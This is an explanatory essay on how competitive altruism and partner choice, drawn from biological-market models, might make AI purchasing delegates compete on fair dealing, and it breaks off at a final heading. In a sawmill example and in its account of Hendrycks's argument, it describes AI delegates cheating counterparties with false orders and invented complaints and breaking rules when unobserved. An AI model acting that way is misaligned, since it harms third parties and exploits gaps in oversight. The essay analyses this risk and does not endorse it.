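# Competitive altruism as a way to make AI delegates compete on cooperativeness

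## What competitive altruism is, and the problem it might solve for AI delegates

Competitive altruism is a process in which individuals compete to be more generous than one another, because others can choose their partners and prefer generous ones. Biologists, who also call it competitive helping, use it to explain why animals and people give help that the recipient may never return. People and firms have begun to let AI agents negotiate, trade and work with others on their behalf. Competitive altruism suggests conditions under which competition might favor the agents that deal fairly, rather than drive them out as some argue it will.

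Suppose three furniture makers each use an AI agent to buy oak, and all three want to buy from the same sawmill, which has room for one more regular customer. Each furniture maker is a principal, the person or firm an agent acts for. Each purchasing agent is a delegate, an AI agent that negotiates, trades or works with others on a principal's behalf. The sawmill, or its sales agent, is the counterparty, the other side in a delegate's dealings.

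A cooperative delegate is disposed or constrained to deal honestly even when exploiting the counterparty would earn its principal more in that encounter. It gives the mill honest forecasts, pays on time and accepts sound deliveries. An uncooperative delegate might promise a large order to get the bulk discount, cancel half of it once the mill has cut the wood, and invent quality complaints to reduce the invoice. The mill has a similar choice between shipping the grade it promised and substituting worse boards.

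### The prisoner's dilemma and how cooperation unravels

Game theorists study such situations with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or to defect. To defect here means to exploit the other side. Four payoffs define the game. A player gets T for exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being the one exploited, and the payoffs fall in that order. The customary figures are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which give the furniture maker these earnings:

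| | Mill cooperates | Mill defects |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Delegate defects | 5 | 1 |

The furniture maker earns more if its delegate defects, whatever the mill does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the mill cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the mill defects. The mill faces the same payoffs, so both defect and earn 1 each, though they would have earned 3 each by cooperating.

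Now suppose many principals share a market in which delegates meet at random. At first every delegate is cooperative and every principal earns 3 per deal. Then one principal switches to an exploitative delegate and earns 5 per deal, while each counterparty's earnings drop from 3 to 0. Other principals notice the better returns and make the same switch. If q is the share of cooperative delegates in the market, a cooperative delegate earns 3q on average and an exploitative one earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. The exploitative delegate earns 1 + q more, which is positive however many cooperators remain, so principals with cooperative delegates always have a reason to switch.

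| Share of cooperative delegates | A cooperative delegate earns | An exploitative delegate earns | Average over all principals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Unraveling is this step-by-step loss of cooperative delegates as principals replace them with exploitative ones that earn more. Once more than half of the principals have switched, even the exploiters earn less than everyone earned at the start. No principal can reverse this alone, because a lone cooperative delegate among exploiters earns 0 while its rivals earn 1. Unraveling can happen even if principals aren't unusually greedy, since each only has to compare two delegates' results at the end of the quarter and keep the better one.

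The arithmetic depends on delegates being paired at random, being unable to walk away, and not knowing beforehand how the other delegate tends to behave. Competitive altruism applies when delegates can instead choose their partners based on how those partners tend to behave.

### The dispute over whether competition selects against constrained AI

Hendrycks (2023) raises a broader version of the worry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that natural selection needs only the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI agents will meet all three. Firms will adapt agents to their own purposes and give them different side-constraints, and some will replace "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law." An agent with the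 weaker constraint may seldom break the law, but it can do so when it would benefit from it and nobody would notice, so it will generally outperform the stricter agent. A conscientious developer cannot stop this by building altruistic AI, since others will build less altruistic agents that outcompete it.

Hendrycks mainly worries that humanity will lose control of its future, but unraveling among delegates requires only the smaller claim that an agent with more options earns more. Hendrycks argues for that claim only in words, and the economist Tyler Cowen objected to this in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). Cowen asked for a formal model in which people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and pointed out that few of us set out to hire ruthless employees.

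The philosophers Boudry and Friederich give a fuller reply in *The Selfish Machine?*. They argue that Lewontin's conditions hold for dog breeding as well as for life in the wild, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs. The result depends on who does the selecting. As long as people decide which AI systems to develop, release and copy, AI is domesticated, and selfish systems need not have an advantage. Market pressure does not automatically change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and partly because of regulation. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion only for AIs that "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision and compete with one another for resources. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes a similar view, arguing that developers and users select AI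 for usefulness, so it is more likely to become sycophantic than selfish.

This reply is weaker than it looks for delegates, because it only gives a reason to expect agents that serve their users, and a purchasing agent that cheats sawmills may serve its user very well. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", and mention dogs that people have bred to be vicious toward anyone but their guardian. The airline case also leaves out harm to people who don't choose the agent. Passengers' choices punish carelessness because the passengers themselves die in a crash, whereas the furniture maker picks the delegate and the sawmill suffers if it is exploitative. Cowen partly concedes this when he writes that how much ruthlessness people want in their agents "depends on context."

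Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, object that even controlled breeding of AI can go wrong, because breeders can test only outward behavior and will miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but answers that animal breeders have always worked that way. A principal choosing a delegate is in much the same position, because it sees the quarter's margin and perhaps a record of negotiations but may never learn how the delegate achieved that margin.

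An experiment gives the argument firmer support. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of twenty AI agents that earned money by answering arithmetic problems. All ran on the same language model and differed only in their standing instructions. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were an altered copy of a successful agent's. In one market, a wrong answer brought a heavy fine, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing but agents paid for every unit of text they produced, and accuracy fell to 10%.

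No agent knew the payment rule, so none of them can have schemed. The task was arithmetic, which is very different from bargaining, and the agents had no counterparties to cheat. Still, the result partly supports both sides of the dispute. Selection favored whatever the market paid for, as Boudry and Friederich would expect, but it also eroded a valuable trait that the market didn't pay for. Fair treatment of counterparties could easily be such a trait.

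Hendrycks lists mechanisms that sustain cooperation in nature and society, including reciprocity, kinship, group selection, conscience and institutions. He allows that reciprocity could arise among AIs, but he expects humans to have too little to offer in return. His list omits partner choice, the ability to pick, refuse or leave one's partners. Partner choice would put the sawmill in something like the airline passenger's position, because an exploitative delegate gets its 5 only if somebody agrees to deal with it. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, the economists Ao and Wu (2026) make the related point against Hendrycks that a constraint on an AI removes some of its options but, if others can see the constraint, also changes how they respond.

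### From biological markets to competitive altruism

For decades, biologists studied cooperation mainly through the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two individuals keep meeting and can answer defection with defection, but neither can leave. In 1994, Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein proposed a model that allows partner choice, the biological market, in which organisms trade goods and services and can switch to a partner who offers a better deal.

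Two decades later, Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, find it puzzling that the field did not include partner choice from the start. They remark that nobody would try to find out why peacocks have such long trains by penning one male with one female, because the trains make sense only when many males display to very choosy females. They think the same holds for almost any cooperation in which partners can choose. For instance, male long-tailed macaques groom females before mating with them, and groom for longer when more adult males are nearby, much as buyers in a market pay more when they have more competitors.

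Hammerstein and Noë also report that after almost half a century of research, convincing examples of cooperation based purely on repeated games were still scarce, while support for models with partner choice had grown steadily. The market theory is their own, so they are not neutral judges. But they do not present partner choice as a replacement for the older models. Leaving a partner hurts that partner much as retaliation would, so choice and control overlap.

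The biologist Gilbert Roberts considered the side of the market that wants to be picked. In 1998 he gave the name "competitive altruism" to the strategy of building a better reputation for helping than one's rivals have. Hammerstein and Noë summarize this as having to be the "best Samaritan" on the block rather than just a good one. One of Roberts's examples was preening. A bird cannot reach the parasites on its own neck and needs another bird to remove them. A flock contains many potential preeners, which compete to form useful partnerships, and a bird that takes preening without giving any ends up without a partner.

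The psychologists Charlie Hardy and Mark Van Vugt brought competitive altruism into the study of human groups in 2006, in a paper titled *Nice Guys Finish First*. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024) repeats their definition of it as a process in which people "attempt to outcompete each other in terms of generosity." Some researchers call much the same thing "reputation-based partner choice." "Altruism" here means giving something up to benefit another, regardless of motive. A purchasing agent that pays early because early payers win suppliers is altruistic in this sense.

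### How it differs from reciprocity and punishment

Several other mechanisms can make cooperation worthwhile, and the sawmill example illustrates how they differ. In direct reciprocity, the same partner returns the favor. For example, the mill ships good oak this month because the buyer paid promptly last month. This requires repeated dealings but no rivals, so it would work just as well with only one furniture maker.

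Indirect reciprocity is repayment by third parties. Another mill hears that the buyer deals fairly and treats the buyer well in return. In the standard models, each individual is randomly assigned someone to help and decides whether to help based on that person's record, or "image score". *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) describes a problem with this arrangement. Individuals damage their own score if they refuse to help a defector, but let defection spread if they help. In the paper's simulations, random pairing led to cycles of cooperation and defection. When individuals could instead choose whom in their group to help, or help nobody, cooperation was almost complete. The boundary between indirect reciprocity and partner choice is therefore not sharp, and a single reputation can serve both.

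Competitive altruism is distinctive because the generous individual's reward is being chosen over rivals, and the chooser need not give anything back. *Why humans might help strangers* states that a place in a mutually productive relationship can by itself compensate the helper. The mill picks the fairest of three buyers because it wants the best customer, so it makes no sacrifice in rewarding that buyer's fairness.

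For the same reason, partners judge generosity against what others offer. *Runaway Competition* observes that help is scarce because helpers give something up to provide it, so the attention one individual receives leaves less for the rest. Valuable partners prefer the most rewarding partner they can get, and according to *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, one way to build an attractive reputation is to provide at least as much as others nearby. A delegate that always pays within thirty days has a good record, but that record may win it nothing if a rival pays within twenty. Under direct reciprocity, the rival's payment times would not have mattered.

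Punishment, by contrast, discourages defection by penalizing it. A trade association might fine the buyer that cancelled its order, but someone has to pay for catching and fining it, whereas a mill that refuses to deal with a known cheat usually benefits. People also don't seem to use punishment to win partners. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* found that players who intervened as third parties did not invest significantly more when an observer could later choose them than when others only watched. In earlier experiments, people did outbid each other in helping, although the designs differed in what the chosen player stood to gain.

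### What must hold for delegates

*Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* describes groups with partner choice as a "market for cooperators", in which cooperators compete for one another and defectors drop out. For a market of AI delegates to work like that, several conditions all have to hold. If any one fails, cooperation can start to unravel again.

1. Choosers see conduct. Visibility is how likely and how accurately others learn of an agent's conduct, or of the constraints on it, before they choose. If the mill cannot tell the three purchasing agents apart, an honest one has no advantage.

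2. Choosers prefer the cooperative, and can afford to. Choosiness is how much cooperation an individual demands before it accepts or keeps a partner. How choosy the mill can be depends on its outside option, meaning what it gets if it declines the deal. A mill with idle saws and no other buyers will take almost anyone.

3. Being chosen pays. The contract must be worth more than the honest dealing that won it cost. In the study of third-party punishers, the chosen player went on to a game in which the new partner could send nothing at all, and the paper offers this as a possible reason why the chance of selection did not raise investment.

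4. Rivals raise their offers. When one delegate wins the mill with prompt payment, the others have to match or beat it, or else leave. The bidding can also overshoot. Runaway competition is bidding in generosity that goes past the level that is best for those involved, as when a buyer gives away its whole margin to keep a supplier.

5. Principals respond by picking cooperative delegates. In nature the bird that preens well gets the partner. Among delegates the agent behaves well and the furniture maker collects the gain, so the furniture maker has to connect the two. If it looks only at the margin on each deal, it will read honest forecasts and prompt payment as money lost, and switch to a delegate that drives harder bargains with a shrinking number of mills.

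## How being chosen can repay the cost of cooperating

A generous act repays its cost, c, when c is less than the rise in the chance of being chosen, Δp, times the value of the partnership, V, or c < Δp × V. If the cost is 2 and the value is 10, the act has to raise the chance by more than 0.2.

The sawmill example can produce the same figures. On a first order, a delegate that deals honestly with an honest mill earns 3 instead of the 5 it could have earned by cheating, so it gives up 2. Suppose the mill then offers one buyer a run of five deals with mutual cooperation at 3 per deal. If the furniture maker's alternative is mutual defection at 1 per deal, the run is worth an extra 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. Three evenly matched buyers would each have a one-in-three chance of getting it. If honesty raises one buyer's chance to 0.6, that buyer gains about 2.7 on average, which is more than the 2 it gave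 up. If honesty raises the chance only to 0.5, the average gain is about 1.7, and the buyer would have done better to cheat.

Only the increase in a buyer's chance of being picked can repay what it spends on cooperating. A buyer that the mill would pick nine times out of ten anyway can raise that chance by at most 0.1, so it has no reason to spend 2.

We also have to subtract what the buyer could get elsewhere from the value of the partnership. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* includes a model of help that nobody sees, where the helper's only reward is that its partner survives to cooperate again. Its payoff equations imply that such help pays when the cost is less than Δw × (1 − f) × V, where Δw is the rise in the partner's chance of surviving and f is the chance of finding a replacement if it dies. In the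 sawmill example, if the buyer had an even chance of finding another mill just as good, the same discount would cut the value of the run of deals from 10 to 5, and honesty would have to raise the buyer's chance of getting those deals by more than 0.4.

"Being chosen" can mean that the mill picks a buyer over its rivals, or that the mill keeps a buyer it could have dropped. The break-even rule applies to both, but they reward different amounts of generosity. A buyer has to be better than the rivals bidding alongside it to be picked, but to be kept it only has to be better than the replacement the mill could expect to find, after allowing for the trouble of finding one. Several of the best-known models are about leaving a partner, so they support the claim that partner choice sustains cooperation but don't show that individuals compete to be more generous than their rivals.

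### Leaving poor partners

*The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation* (McNamara, Barta and colleagues, 2008) simulated a large population in which each individual had a lifelong level of choosiness and of cooperativeness, meaning the effort it put into producing benefits for its partner. In each round, pairs played a game in which each player did best by leaving the hard work to the other. Partners could then stay together or split up, and after a split each got a new partner at random (Yam, *Choosiness for Cooperation*). Finding a new partner was costly. Individuals couldn't adjust their effort to what their partner did, so they could respond to a lazy partner only by leaving.

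Cooperation evolved even from an uncooperative population, because choosiness and cooperativeness reinforced each other. Suppose a few individuals are slightly more helpful than the rest. Somebody who demands a little more than average will leave the worst partners and sometimes find one of these better ones, so choosiness spreads. Uncooperative individuals then keep losing partners, and each new search sets them back, so cooperativeness spreads too. As the available partners improve, it becomes worthwhile to demand even more.

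According to the University of Bristol's *Why it pays to be choosy*, leaving a partner is worthwhile only if better partners exist and there is enough time left to benefit from one.

McNamara and colleagues describe this feedback as competitive altruism, but the competition is indirect. Each individual in the model is paired with a stranger and decides whether to keep that partner, rather than comparing several candidates and choosing the most generous. Other people's generosity matters to an individual only because it raises the standard that the individual's partner can set.

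Some field evidence comes from house sparrows, which raise their young in pairs. Schwagmeyer (2014), in *Partner switching can favour cooperation in a biological market*, found that sparrows were more likely to switch partners when a breeding attempt had been less successful relative to the number of eggs laid. Switching was most common when females had more alternative males available. Females that switched later did as well as females that stayed, but males that switched still did worse than males that stayed. Males in stable pairs had over 25% more reproductive success than average, as the model would predict. Some of that advantage came from having older and more fertile mates, so the figure does not isolate the benefit of being helpful.

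### Why partners have to keep differing

Leaving a partner makes sense only if partners differ. Suppose a mill expects ten more deals this season. It earns 3 per deal with a cooperative buyer and 1 with an exploitative buyer, which it has to protect itself against. Replacing a buyer costs 4 in total, and the mill cannot tell beforehand what the new buyer will be like.

| Share of cooperative buyers | Average gain from replacing an exploitative buyer | Chance of having one | Value of being willing to switch |
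|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2 | 90% | 0 (the mill stays put) |
| 50% | 6 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 90% | 14 | 10% | 1.4 |
| 100% | 16 | 0% | 0 |

Choosiness is worthless when every buyer is good, and also when almost every buyer is bad, because the replacement will probably be bad too. Suppose the mill has to check invoices and cancellations to tell honest buyers from exploitative ones, and that checking costs 0.5 a season. Once about 97% of buyers are honest, checking costs more than it saves. Mills that stop checking then earn slightly more than mills that continue, and exploitative buyers can return unnoticed.

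Foster and Kokko (2006), in *Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms*, found this collapse in a model of hosts and the symbionts that live on them, such as plants and the bacteria in their roots. Hosts could direct more of their aid to the more cooperative symbionts, but choosing carried a fitness penalty. Choice and cooperation both spread at first. Once choice had removed the uncooperative symbionts, it brought hosts only the penalty, so they evolved to stop choosing. The symbionts then stopped cooperating, and so did the hosts. The penalty didn't have to be large for this to happen. In one such run, it never exceeded 5% of hosts' fitness, and it was below 2% when the symbionts' cooperation disappeared.

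A steady supply of cheats prevented the collapse if it was large enough. Foster and Kokko let some symbionts arrive each generation from a source population that included uncooperative ones. Cooperation still died out when one symbiont in 100,000 was a newcomer, but it rose and fell in cycles at one in 10,000 and was stable at one in 100.

McNamara and colleagues likewise found that the level at which cooperativeness settled depended critically on the amount of variation that mutation and similar processes maintained. *Variation and the response to variation as a basis for successful cooperation* (McNamara and Leimar, 2010) argues more generally that even small differences between individuals can stabilize cooperation by maintaining the need to deal with cheats.

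A market of delegates would probably continue to include some cheats, because principals would keep being tempted to try one. A more likely problem than a shortage of cheats is that checking would lapse after a long period with little cheating. Another problem would arise if nearly every furniture maker used the same agent with the same instructions, because mills would then gain nothing from choosing among buyers, whether the buyers were all honest or all dishonest.

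### Search costs and short relationships

If only three deals remained instead of ten, the mill in the half-honest market would lose 1 on average by replacing an exploitative buyer. Short relationships therefore discourage switching partners, as expensive searches do. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2017) combines the two factors in a single ratio, the rate at which individuals meet new partners divided by the rate at which partnerships end. An individual should be picky when this ratio is high and accept almost anyone when it is low.

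This suggests that easy partner search is good for cooperation, but it also helps exploiters replace partners they lose. Johnstone and Bshary (2008), in *Mutualism, market effects and partner control*, studied this with a model of cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger "client" fish but can cheat by biting healthy tissue. Most clients can only respond by swimming away. In the model, the cleaner sets how much it bites, the client sets how long it stays, and both then spend time looking for a new partner. Cleaners bit more when clients were plentiful, since they could soon replace a client that left. When clients were scarce, cleaners bit less, and clients became less tolerant because they could easily find another cleaner. If clients were scarce enough and the temptation to cheat was modest, cleaners did best by not biting at all.

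For the same reason, a search cost that falls on everyone can sometimes favor cooperators. *Evolution of Decisions in Population Games with Sequentially Searching Individuals* (2015) describes populations whose members meet potential partners one at a time and can accept or decline each one. When searching was free and individuals had two chances to meet a partner, defection took over in the prisoner's dilemma because defectors could also hold out for a cooperator. When each new round of searching reduced an individual's payoff, high levels of cooperation could evolve, because cooperators turned defectors away and defectors then searched longer and lost more of their payoff.

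Leaving therefore works best when the mill can easily replace a buyer but a dishonest buyer cannot easily replace the mill. Software agents might well make it easy for both to find new partners. A delegate that can approach hundreds of mills in an afternoon can quickly replace a mill that treats it badly, or one that it has cheated.

### Leaving when nobody has a record

An exploiter in such a market could cheat once, leave before its partner could respond, and do the same to a stranger. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) studied how this option affects cooperation. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could leave their partner after any round. Those without a partner entered a pool and got a new one at random. They knew nothing about a new partner's past, so reputation and competition to be chosen played no role.

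The defect-and-run strategy makes full cooperation from the first round impossible to sustain. If everyone cooperates with strangers, an exploiter that always defects and leaves earns 5 on every deal, while everyone else earns at most 3. The remedy is for partners to defect for one or more opening rounds and start cooperating only if both have stayed. Researchers call these opening rounds the trust-building phase, though Graser and colleagues admit that the name is a little odd, since partners build trust by staying rather than by defecting.

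The opening has to be long enough. Suppose that outside events end one partnership in ten after each deal, and that a rare exploiter waits out the opening, defects in the first cooperative deal and leaves. With the usual payoffs, the average earnings per deal are:

| Opening deals without cooperation | Loyal partners earn | The exploiter earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.89 |
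| 2 | 2.62 | 2.20 |

Two cautious deals are enough here, but one is not quite enough. The two deals cost loyal partners about an eighth of what they would have earned by trusting each other from the start. A real mill could do something similar with small trial orders, which limit what a new customer can steal.

Graser and colleagues ran evolutionary simulations with and without the option to leave. Cooperation was at least as high with the option for every combination of settings they tried, and 42% higher on average, even though leaving lets cheats escape retaliation. They warn against reading much into the 42%, because it is an average over settings in which the benefit of cooperation ranged from 1 to 6 times its cost, and they chose the upper limit somewhat arbitrarily. A limit of 5 would have made the difference larger, and a limit of 7 would have made it smaller. With or without the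 option, cooperation regularly broke down and had to re-establish itself, and even in the most favorable setting it averaged 78.5%.

Part of the increase came from sorting. Cooperators stay with cooperators and leave defectors, so the pool of available partners fills with defectors, which mostly meet one another. To see how much this matters, Graser and colleagues compared two responses to a defector, leaving it or staying and defecting against it from then on. When defectors are rare, staying limits their earnings more, because leaving frees them to exploit someone else. When defectors are more common, sorting can make leaving the better defense. When both strategies competed in a population with players that always defected, players that left did better than players that stayed to retaliate in every case except those where defection was going to win anyway.

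The option to leave also helped populations escape from universal defection. In a population where everyone defects, a strategy that defects and then leaves does no worse than the rest, so it can become common by chance. Once it is common, a newcomer can succeed by defecting once, staying, and then cooperating only if its partner also stayed, because staying lets two such newcomers recognize each other.

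All of this cooperation comes from players leaving their partners. A player in these simulations gains nothing by being more generous than a rival, since no one compares the two.

### Being picked on the strength of a record

Roberts's simulations isolate the other effect. Donations were one-off, so nobody had a relationship to leave. Each donation cost the giver 1 and brought the recipient 2. When all willing givers could seek out a recipient whose last move was to help, 96% of moves were cooperative, compared with 52% under random pairing.

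That result came from a model that assumed choosiness, so Roberts also let it evolve. Individuals inherited either a preference for recipients with a good record or a habit of accepting whomever they met. Cooperation still averaged about 88%, although only about half of the population used choosy strategies. The others presumably lost little by not choosing, since most of those they met were cooperators anyway. But they could not have sustained cooperation by themselves. Across the ten simulations, cooperation was higher where choosy cooperative strategies were more common, but not where unchoosy cooperative strategies were. Defectors also invaded from time to time.

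Roberts found that some donors remained choosy even when repeatedly rejecting candidates put them at risk of missing their turn. When each rejection halved a donor's chance of taking part, cooperation fell to 80% and the share of choosy donors to 43%. When each rejection cut the chance to a tenth, cooperation was 72% and the choosy share was 37%.

For a market of delegates, this means that not every mill has to study its customers' records, as long as many do. But the simulations depended on everyone knowing everyone else's last move, and a record was either good or bad. An individual that had just helped was as attractive as any other that had, so it had no reason to do more. Generosity escalates only when choosers compare how much each individual gives.

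### When there is nothing better to do

These models assume that two willing partners always have something worthwhile to do together. Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, point out that cooperation often requires a resource as well, such as prey for a hunting party. They simulated 100 individuals spread over patches of resources. Two was the best number of individuals to exploit a patch. At every step, each individual could see how many others were on each patch and how generous they had been, then choose where to go. Investing 5 was best for the investor, while investing 10 was best for the group. Individuals could not adjust their investment to their partners' generosity, so they could not retaliate by investing less.

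Cooperation evolved only when there were at least 50 patches, enough for everyone to work in pairs. With fewer, the patches were overcrowded. Individuals had no reason to attract partners by being generous, because another arrival was unwelcome and partners would come anyway for lack of an alternative. Ecoffet and colleagues mention lionesses, which often hunt in groups larger than is best for them. When the researchers fixed the number of patches at 20 and varied the population, cooperation evolved only between about 2 and 40 individuals. When the best group size was three or more, cooperation failed to evolve at any number of patches, because one member's generosity made too little difference to the group's quality. Making it costly to move also reduced cooperation.

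In this model, a generous individual attracts partners to its patch and a stingy one loses them. Both effects depend on partners having somewhere else to go.

The result seems to conflict with the biological market described earlier, where traders offer more when many of them compete for few partners. But in Noë and Hammerstein's 1994 model, nobody can take what a partner has to offer without the partner's consent, while the patches in the simulation had no owner who could turn anyone away. Three furniture makers competing for one place at a sawmill have to outbid each other because the mill can refuse two of them. If a trading platform matched orders to mills automatically, or let any delegate join a shared project, the same buyers would have no reason to be generous.

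## How far rivals raise their offers, and who gains

When the mill can turn the furniture makers away, how far they raise their offers depends largely on how much more business it gives the most generous one. If a slightly better offer wins much more business, all the furniture makers can end up worse off than if they had agreed beforehand to make moderate offers.

### A model of competitive helping

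The psychologist Pat Barclay published a mathematical model of this kind of bidding in 2011. Erin Wild and Monica Cojocaru, mathematicians at the University of Guelph, corrected and extended it in *Runaway Competition*. Everyone in the model is both a helper and a chooser. Each decides how much help to produce, then divides it among the others according to how much each gives. The rule for dividing comes from learning experiments in which animals split their time between food sources roughly in proportion to what each yields.

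The model has five quantities:

- h is the help an individual gives, measured by what it costs.
- r is the help it receives from all the others.
- m is the most that received help could ever be worth to it.
- x sets how slowly the value of extra help tails off. An individual that receives mx units of help gets half of m. If it can learn a skill by watching somebody once, x is low.
- z is how sharply choosers reward the more generous. Suppose one individual gives twice as much as another. It gets the same attention as the other when z is 0, twice as much when z is 1, and four times as much when z is 2.

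An individual's payoff is the value of the help it receives minus the cost of the help it gives:

payoff = mr / (mx + r) − h

Wild and Cojocaru split the population into two types. Members of a type all give the same amount and change it together. In a large, evenly split population with m = 1 and x = 0.5, if one type gives slightly more, its members get back (1 + z)/2 units of help for every extra unit. Half a unit comes back because their own type supplies half of the help in circulation, and z/2 comes back because they now attract a larger share of it. Both types keep raising their help until giving more would no longer leave them better off, which happens when h reaches √(x(z + 1)/2) − x.

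| z | Help each individual gives | Value of the help it receives | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.293 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.366 | 0.423 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.725 | 0.592 | −0.133 |

The efficient level of generosity is the level that gives everyone the highest payoff when all give the same amount. Here it is √x − x, or 0.207, which is exactly the level that proportional reward produces. With z = 1 in a large population, each individual gets back just what it gives, so its payoff reflects both the full loss and the full benefit from its help. It therefore stops increasing its help when another unit would no longer raise its payoff.

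When z is 2, an extra unit of help brings back one and a half units, with the extra half unit taken from the other type. The other type has the same reason to give more. Once both have raised their help, neither has a larger share than before, and both are giving more than the help is worth. At z = 3, the bidding has used up the population's entire potential gain, so everyone earns what they would have earned if nobody had helped.

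In this model, somebody always receives the help. The loss comes from diminishing returns, because past the efficient level each extra unit is worth less to the recipient than what the giver gives up to provide it.

Assuming that types move together makes the competition milder. If each individual in a large population changes its help alone, an extra unit of help returns z units rather than (1 + z)/2. As long as everyone stays in the competition, help then settles at √(xz) − x. Proportional reward still gives the efficient 0.207, but z = 2 is now enough to raise help to 0.5 and eliminate everyone's gains. Furniture makers who set their delegates' instructions separately are closer to this case.

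### What the correction changed

Barclay concluded that helping increases with the number of individuals in the market. In *Runaway Competition*, Wild and Cojocaru report that it levels off, and that beyond about 200 individuals the number no longer matters. They say this seems to contradict the title of Barclay's paper, but the disagreement is smaller than that suggests. In earlier conference slides, Cojocaru and Wild (2014) let every individual set its own help, with m = 10, x = 0.4 and z = 1. Help settled at 1.963 with 10 individuals, 2.260 with 50 and 2.293 with 100, compared with an efficient level of 2.325. They accept there that help tends to rise with the size of the market, but call the increase "not dramatic".

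Most of the rise comes when the market is very small. The condition behind those figures gives a help level of about 0.47 with three individuals and 1.48 with five. Adding two rival customers would therefore make a great difference if a mill had three to choose from, but hardly any if it had fifty.

Wild and Cojocaru also say Barclay's formula for the settled level of help is incorrect. Barclay compared one unusual individual with all the others, and Wild and Cojocaru point out that two groups of unequal size will not generally settle on the same amount of help. But biologists usually test whether a strategy is stable by asking whether a lone deviator could do better, so the two formulas partly answer different questions.

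The correction affects Barclay's other conclusions more. As z rises, the individuals that keep competing give more, but fewer of them keep competing, which qualifies Barclay's conclusion that helping increases with z. Barclay's finding that helping is greatest when x is low to intermediate holds only up to z = 1. In the evenly split population, help peaks when x is (z + 1)/8, which is 0.25 under proportional reward (z = 1) and 0.5 when z = 3. When choosing is sharp, rivals therefore bid most heavily over help that recipients need in larger amounts.

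Barclay also concluded that helping can spread among individuals that make no effort to help, as long as they still provide some help effortlessly. Without this effortless help, a lone helper spends effort and receives nothing, so it does worse than everyone around it. Wild and Cojocaru add that helping can still start if at least two individuals begin at the same time, because each then gets the other's full attention. A single honest delegate in a market of cheats would need the luck of another becoming honest at the same time, or a counterparty that was already honest.

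### Dropping out, and what costless help does

When z is above 1, the two types may settle on very different levels, with one giving nothing, because sharp choosing leaves those who give little with almost nothing in return. Suppose z is 2, one type gives 0.30 and the other gives 0.05. The less generous type receives only about 0.009 in return, which leaves its payoff at −0.03. Giving slightly more would lower its payoff further, so it cuts its help step by step until it gives nothing and its payoff is 0. Both types keep giving only if they start at fairly similar levels.

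In *Runaway Competition*, once one type has dropped out, the other gives the efficient 0.207. When individuals could also switch types, the non-givers eventually joined the givers, and the whole population ended up at the efficient level. This result depends on all the givers adjusting together. In simulations with 200 individuals who each set their own help, as z rose, those who stayed in the competition gave more and earned less, until their payoffs were negative, and more of the others gave nothing.

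Biologists use the term "passive help" for benefits that an individual provides merely by going about its business. For example, a furniture maker whose truck passes the mill anyway might deliver the mill's mail. If every individual provides a little passive help, rivals can't quietly drop out of the competition, because one that has stopped making an effort still attracts some attention, and a small effort can raise that attention considerably.

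Suppose again that z is 2 and that the more generous type provides 0.2 in all. If the type that has dropped out still provides 0.05 at no loss to itself, each small addition to its help brings in about 1.16 times what it gives up, so it starts competing again. If it provides only 0.02 without loss, the same addition would bring in less than half of what it gives up, and it would stay out. In the simulations, both types competed in every run once the help provided without loss passed a threshold. This threshold was very low for z near 1 and rose slowly as z increased.

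This is the runaway competition of the paper's title. Costless help doesn't raise the total help individuals provide, because they reduce their active help by the same amount. But it keeps everyone in a contest that some would otherwise have left, and payoffs just above the threshold could still be negative.

Types in these simulations can get stuck giving help that leaves them worse off than giving nothing, because they can change their help only in tiny steps. At z = 5, a type that earns −0.133 would earn 0 if it stopped giving altogether, but a small cut would lose it more through reduced attention than it saved by giving less. A principal can withdraw a delegate overnight, so it has less reason to get stuck this way. If principals notice their losses, the bidding would naturally end at a payoff of about zero, when winning business is worth no more than going without it.

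Wild and Cojocaru mention the potlatch, the gift-giving feast of First Nations on the Northwest Coast of North America, as competitive altruism that sometimes ended in economic collapse. Their one-sentence mention is weak evidence that competition in generosity often goes that far. Fuentes (2025), in *Ecology and the evolution of cooperation by partner choice and reciprocity*, starts from the opposite observation, that organisms help one another less than would be best for their population. Too little cooperation may well be the more common problem, and the models mainly show when too much can arise.

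### When individuals match their demands to what they give

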